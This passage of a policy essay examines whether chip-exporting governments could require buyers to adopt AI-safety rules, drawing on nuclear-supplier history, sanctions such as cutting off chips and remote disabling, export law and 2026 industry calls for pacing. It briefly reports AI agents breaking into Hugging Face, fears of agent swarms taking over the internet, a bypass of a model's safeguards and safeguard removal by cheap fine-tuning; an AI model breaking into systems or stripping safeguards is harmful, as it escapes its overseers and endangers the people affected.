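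The biggest difference between plutonium and model weights is that weights can be copied. India could not use the same kilogram of plutonium in two bombs, but a developer can hand over or delete one copy of a model and keep another. No inspector can confirm that every copy is gone. A promise to keep a model's safeguards in place is equally unreliable once the model is published. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

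The claim would therefore be most useful before the model's release, when the buyer still has the only copies and wants more chips. After release, the exporter could use the claim to justify a penalty but not to get the model back.

### Stopping new chips, spares and updates

The simplest sanction requires no changes to the chip. The exporting government refuses further licences, and the manufacturer stops supplying spare parts and software updates. Exporters can do this today after any kind of breach.

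Suppose Veldara has 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power when the exporters cut it off. That would be a lot for a mid-sized country, since the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025 and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites.

How fast Veldara's share would shrink depends on growth elsewhere. The computing used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The world's total stock may be growing more slowly. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and a dollar usually buys more computing power with each generation of chips, so a doubling every twelve months is a cautious alternative. If Veldara buys nothing more and keeps all its chips working, its share after *t* years is 1 per cent × 2^(−*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling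 time in years:

| Time since the cut-off | World total doubles every 12 months | World total doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 2 years | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 3 years | 0.13% | 0.02% |

A lack of spares has a fairly small additional effect. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, 86 per cent would still work after three years, and Veldara's share in the slower case would be 0.11 per cent instead of 0.13 per cent.

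However, the chips would still be useful. Suppose Veldara had 200,000 chips as fast as the H100 and ran them at 40 per cent of their full speed. At the time of the cut-off, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two weeks. Three years later, after some chips had failed, the same run would take 17 days, and better methods would probably produce a stronger model from it. A cut-off would therefore do much more to keep Veldara's companies from competing with the leaders than to stop them from building a single dangerous system.

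An exporter can penalize a buyer by stopping software updates, but old software keeps working, so the buyer may not miss the updates until its developers want new tools or someone finds a security flaw. Withholding the fix for that flaw could make it easier to steal the models on the buyer's machines, which would defeat part of the purpose of a safety condition. Exporters should probably keep supplying security fixes even while they withhold other updates.

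Maintenance may be a better lever for chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Faisal notes that an earlier version would have banned the servicing.

A complete cut-off also removes the buyer's reason to keep cooperating. A Veldaran company that expected nothing more from Nvidia might stop running Fleet Intelligence and refuse the next audit, and the exporter would know less than it did before the breach. The exporter could keep some influence by withholding only new chips at first and continuing to supply spare parts for as long as the buyer let auditors in.

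### Abuse, attack and distrust

Gomes's fear that a government might slow down foreign chips to hurt a competitor applies even more to switching them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names this political leverage as the main objection to remote disabling, which it rates as politically speculative.

Gomes would require several parties to sign first, and another proposal would require the consent of all or most of a group of governments. No one has designed such a system in detail or settled what happens when a signatory does not answer. If the licence then lapses, a minor dispute or a broken server could stop Veldara's banks and hospitals. If it renews automatically, an ally on the panel could protect a violator by staying silent. Automatic renewal unless a majority votes against it seems better, because a wrongful shutdown would immediately harm people who had broken no promise.

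The renewal system would also be a target for attackers. Anyone who gained control of it might be able to stop data centres in many countries, and a software error could have the same effect. Designers can reduce the damage by making unlicensed chips slow down before they stop, allowing a grace period, and exempting chips in hospitals and other essential services. But each of these protections also helps a violator. A 90-day licence can give a violator up to 90 days to finish a training run after the exporter decides to cut it off, and the violator could use exempt chips for other work.

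Buyers may also suspect that the chips contain more than the exporter has disclosed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a model of export controls in which very strict rules encourage a rival to develop its own technology, while lax ones let evasion continue. Gomes makes a related argument about AI in general, that users who lose access to supervised services move to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models running on their own machines, where nobody can check what they do.

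Exporters can answer some of this suspicion by publishing the design of the security parts. OpenTitan and Caliptra are existing open designs for such parts, and outside engineers can study them. Gomes would also offer buyers benefits in return, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, so that more of them stay where auditors can see their work.

Buyers already accept fairly intrusive terms when chips are scarce. Nvidia reportedly asks neoclouds for a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Neoclouds have little choice because their business depends on renting out Nvidia's chips, but a government with an offer from Huawei may be less willing to accept such terms. It would find a location check or an audit easier to accept than an off-switch, since neither can shut down its hospitals.

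## Whether exporting governments will ask for safety

Many buyers of American chips would probably accept a safety test, since buyers have already accepted location monitoring, customer checks and large investment pledges. No exporting government has published a rule that requires such a test.

The table sorts the main conditions that exporting governments attached to chip sales, or formally proposed, between October 2022 and early December 2026. Commercial conditions bring the exporter money or protect its home customers. Strategic conditions change which country depends on which. The last column includes only conditions that would make the recipient test, report or limit AI work that could cause serious harm.

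| Measure | Diversion and security | Commercial | Strategic | AI safety conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence controls, 2022–2023 | Destination and user | – | – | – |
| G42 deal, 2024 | Security assurances | – | Give up Chinese stakes and Huawei equipment | Unclear |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Site security, staff vetting, chip counts | – | Half of American cloud companies' computing power stays in the US | Human-rights guideline (borderline) |
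| UAE campus, May 2025 | Customer screening | Matching investment in the US | American companies run the data centres | – |
| H20 licences, August 2025 | – | 15 per cent of sales | – | – |
| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Security and reporting | – | – | – |
| H200 rule and import duty, January 2026 | End-use checks, limits on sharing weights | 25 per cent duty, American customers first | – | – |
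| Draft global rule, February 2026 (withdrawn) | Monitoring, site visits | Investment in US data centres | Security guarantees | – |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Checks on customers' ownership | – | – | – |
| Chip Security Act (pending) | Checks for diversion | – | – | – |

Nine of the ten measures contain a diversion or security condition. Four contain commercial terms, and four contain strategic ones. None has a clear, published condition on AI safety.

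The 2025 human-rights guideline comes closest to a safety condition, since some people count mass surveillance among the harms that AI safety rules should prevent. But it dealt with deliberate abuse and required no tests for dangerous abilities. Even a broad definition of safety therefore yields only one safety condition, and BIS never enforced it.

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that its partnership with G42 was backed by binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments about secure and "responsible" AI, but the text of those assurances is not public. They could include a safety promise, as could the unpublished terms for G42 and Humain.

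### Commercial interest

Nuclear suppliers were also slow to ask for full-scope safeguards. Canada began in 1976, and the group as a whole followed sixteen years later. Strulak, who chaired the Warsaw meeting, thinks the main reason was that some suppliers feared losing sales if they went beyond the 1977 terms. Others tried to start a discussion of full-scope safeguards in the mid-1980s but failed. He rejects the Cold War as an explanation because countries in both blocs had tried to revive the group.

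In his account, the Gulf War did the most to revive the group. It showed that many members had sold Iraq large amounts of material, equipment and technology that ended up in its bomb programme.

The war explains the revival better than it explains the safeguards rule. Japan and Germany had already adopted the full-scope requirement before the war began. Iraq, as a member of the NPT, already had a full-scope agreement, so the Warsaw condition would not have blocked any sales to it. The group responded directly to Iraq with a separate set of controls on about 65 dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. It also adopted the safeguards rule at the same meeting, probably because alarm over Iraq had made governments willing to act and the proposal was already familiar.

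Commercial interest also affects chip exports, and industry protests helped end the Diffusion Rule. But commercial interest alone does not explain the empty column. A government that cared only about sales would not have imposed a 25 per cent duty or considered making a buyer's country finance American data centres, both of which cost far more than an outside safety test.

Nuclear suppliers also faced more competition. A supplier that insisted on full-scope safeguards in 1980 could lose the contract to one that didn't, and Strulak presents common conditions as a way to keep any supplier from gaining an unfair advantage. In 2026 American firms had few foreign rivals for the most advanced chips, so they risked less by asking buyers for safety commitments.

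AI also caused alarm in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. But the agents belonged to an American company, so the natural response is a rule for American companies. Iraq alarmed the nuclear suppliers because their own exports had helped it. Governments that export chips might need a similar shock, such as a disaster caused by a model that a foreign buyer trained on American chips, before they see safety as an export question.

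### What export law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. Its foreign-policy aims include protecting human rights, which gave the Diffusion Rule's guideline a firm basis, but the Act does not mention AI safety. The government could still easily justify a requirement to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, because the Act covers weapons of mass destruction. It would have to use general foreign-policy grounds to justify a requirement aimed at accidents that involve no weapon or enemy.

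BIS has interpreted its powers broadly before. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* says that in October 2022 the agency told Americans they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. BIS reasoned that such help could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction, which CSIS calls a novel judgment.

The government went further with its June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave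 no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* for Fox Business. In under three weeks, the government had used export law to make a developer answer for its model's safeguards, although no AI safety statute existed. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an "export". A condition on chips would avoid that objection, because the chip leaves the country.

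BIS could also impose a safety condition quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the agency issued its November rule without prior notice and comment, citing the 2018 Act. Speed matters because buyers rush to order before a new rule takes effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until that summer and autumn. China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to figures that CSIS cites.

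The allies have narrower laws, which CSIS examined as tools for restricting China. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can each require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment beyond what international agreements list, but their rules about what a foreign customer does with the goods mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. These findings suggest that the rules offer at best a weak legal basis for requiring buyers to test whether their AI models could help with biological weapons, and almost none for requiring them to report large training runs.

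The Netherlands has the most useful wording. Article 9 of the EU's export regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for human rights reasons or for "public security, including the prevention of acts of terrorism". The Dutch government based its 2023 rule on chipmaking machines on this article, and it could reasonably argue that dangerous AI threatens public security. But ASML sells its machines to chip factories, so a Dutch condition on AI development would have to pass from ASML to TSMC, then to Nvidia, and then to the chips' buyers. Dutch law has no close equivalent of the American rule that covers foreign products made with American technology.

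Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence in 2023 using a law first passed in 1949. Its list of restricted foreign customers covers only those connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. South Korea has repeatedly, for non-military reasons, stopped companies from moving technology to China, under a law that protects the competitiveness of Korean industry. Taiwan has gone furthest towards controls on China as a whole, and restricts its own citizens and firms from helping the Chinese chip industry. Its government could presumably refuse licences for TSMC's chips, but officials in all three places would probably want a new law before they refused one because of a foreign developer's safety practices.

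A condition set by an allied government would also be easier to avoid. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licences did not apply. American controls are harder to avoid in this way. CSIS notes that a December 2024 rule defines US-origin chips so broadly that effectively every chip in the world qualifies.

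Exporters that wanted a common rule would struggle to use the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group for controls on dual-use goods. Every member has to agree before the group adds an item, Russia is a member, and the process can take three years. A safety condition would suit the group better than the existing chip controls in one respect, because it would apply to every buyer and Wassenaar's founding document forbids measures against particular states.

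CSIS concludes that a lack of legal power cannot fully explain why allies did less than Washington wanted, since the Dutch and Japanese governments eventually acted under laws they already had. It explains even less about why the United States has not asked chip buyers for safety commitments, since BIS has had the power to do so since 2018.

### Demanding abroad what is voluntary at home

If the US government asked a buyer to regulate its own AI developers, the buyer could point out that Congress has not regulated American ones. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence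 Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by adopting transparency laws for AI developers, as Amodei recounts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But Veldara would be negotiating with the federal government, which would be asking for a national law that the United States itself lacks.

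The nuclear-weapon states weren't bound by such a rule either, but they imposed one on buyers, and nearly every buyer accepted it. A supply condition is evidently possible even with a double standard.

The nuclear suppliers were less hypocritical as a group than this suggests. Of the eight governments that adopted the full-scope requirement on their own before 1992, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The other seven had all accepted inspection of their own nuclear industries and were asking buyers to do the same. The weapon states had also promised under the NPT, in return for their privileged position, to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate on disarmament. Since 1980 an agreement has allowed the IAEA to inspect civilian plants in the United States.

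Despite these concessions, many developing countries resented the group. Strulak writes that they called it a cartel and accused it of discriminating for political and commercial reasons, and that it still had this reputation in 1993.

A chip condition would start from a weaker position, because the United States has the most control over supply but one of the weaker claims to set the standard. The European Union has its AI Act, and South Korea has had a binding AI law since January 2026, so the Dutch and South Korean governments could ask buyers for safety rules without hypocrisy. But they supply chipmaking machines and memory, while the finished chips come mostly from American companies.

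Washington could reduce the problem by asking foreign buyers to do no more than American companies have agreed to do. For example, it could require a foreign company that buys more than 10,000 advanced chips to accept the kind of independent audit that the September accord describes. The audit would still be voluntary for American companies. G42 might point this out and still sign, just as the UAE agreed to match its own data centres with investment in America without receiving a matching promise.

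Reciprocity probably matters more for keeping a condition than for introducing one. Other chip-supplying countries would be reluctant to adopt a rule that its main sponsor did not follow, and buyers would feel justified in leaving as soon as they had another supplier. Concern about reciprocity does not explain why Washington never asked buyers for safety commitments, since the US government has shown little reluctance to set one-sided terms on money or China.

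### A rival's gain and a buyer's accident

The remaining explanation is that exporting governments worry more about what China might do with the chips than about what might go wrong in Malaysia. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, speaking about American leadership in AI and chips in December 2023: "No way are we going to let them catch up." The Republican administration that took office in 2025 changed most of the details but kept adding conditions to prevent diversion.

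Johnson sees a safety motive in the November 2026 rule, which he connects with growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. Officials may well have had such concerns, but the rule classifies customers by ownership and does not take their safety tests into account.

The order to Anthropic in June followed the same pattern. It cut off only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, although any bypass that made Fable 5 dangerous would have been as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no other way to comply.

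These priorities are easier to defend in the short term. Few chip buyers outside the United States and China train models near the frontier. American companies will also run the data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus, and if they do the most advanced training there, the US government can regulate them through American law without asking anything of the UAE. The priorities will become harder to defend as training methods improve and ordinary buyers can do more with the chips they have.

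No published document shows BIS considering a safety condition and rejecting it, so its motive has to be inferred from what it did ask for. Fear of a rival fits best. It explains why BIS set many conditions on location and ownership, and why it was willing to impose them even when American companies lost sales. Commercial interest explains some of the rest, particularly the terms that bring in investment.

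### The calls for pacing in 2026

During 2026 a growing number of people in the AI industry asked the US government for binding rules, most of which would apply to American developers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, is the main exception.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". The members would also coordinate the safety rules he wants in the United States, where outside examiners would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that failed. Together, these ideas amount to a full-scope condition, because a country would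 gain access to chips by adopting rules for all its frontier developers.

The essay leaves that condition fairly loose. It says members "should have to" reject AI-powered repression, but says only that safety rules would work better with international coordination. It proposes no inspectors and no penalty for a member that stops testing. Each country would also keep "full authority over its own affairs", which is hard to reconcile with a foreign body judging whether its regulator is doing a proper job. Belfield's agreement has an agency to make that judgment, and Amodei's coalition would need something similar before a member could lose its chips for neglecting safety.

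*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, followed in July. Nolan (2026) put the number higher a day later, in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement doesn't mention chips or exports, but such tools could still help an exporter, because a method for checking that one company has slowed its research could also be used to check another company's promise to a chip supplier.

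In his September essay, Amodei returned to chips, advising Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also asked for action against smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation.

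In November Amodei turned to legislation. His five principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reason for wanting a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." An American statute would bind all American developers. Congress could also write it to cover foreign companies that sell models in the United States, but it would not reach a Veldaran company that used imported chips to train a model for its own market.

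On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke that day, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. None of the proposals that VandeHei and Allen describe depends on chip exports. They note that the US government had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

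David Sacks objected that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He wrote that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now build. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates usually answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

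Sacks was talking about domestic law, and his objection has less force against some export conditions. A company that imports 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips is not a start-up, and an exporter can exempt small orders, as the Diffusion Rule did. The objection keeps its force against a full-scope condition with a low threshold, because the buyer's government would have to impose the same fixed costs on every small developer in the country. His warning about Huawei would apply to both kinds of condition.

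None of the prominent chip bills in Congress calls for buyers to regulate AI. The Chip Security Act concerns diversion, the MATCH Act concerns China's chip factories, and the OVERWATCH bill, which Amodei also supports, would give Congress a chance to block sales of advanced chips to adversaries. Anthropic's draft on model testing deals with safety, but it targets developers and does not make chip exports depend on the buyer's laws.

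A binding American law would remove the reciprocity problem and give BIS a standard to copy into licences. It would also create a staff who could tell a serious safety test from a poor one. It would not by itself make officials care more about accidents in buyer countries, and they could pass the law without changing the export rules. They could also add a modest safety duty before any law exists. BIS is still taking comments on its November rule, and any of the companies that asked for regulation could propose such a duty in a comment.
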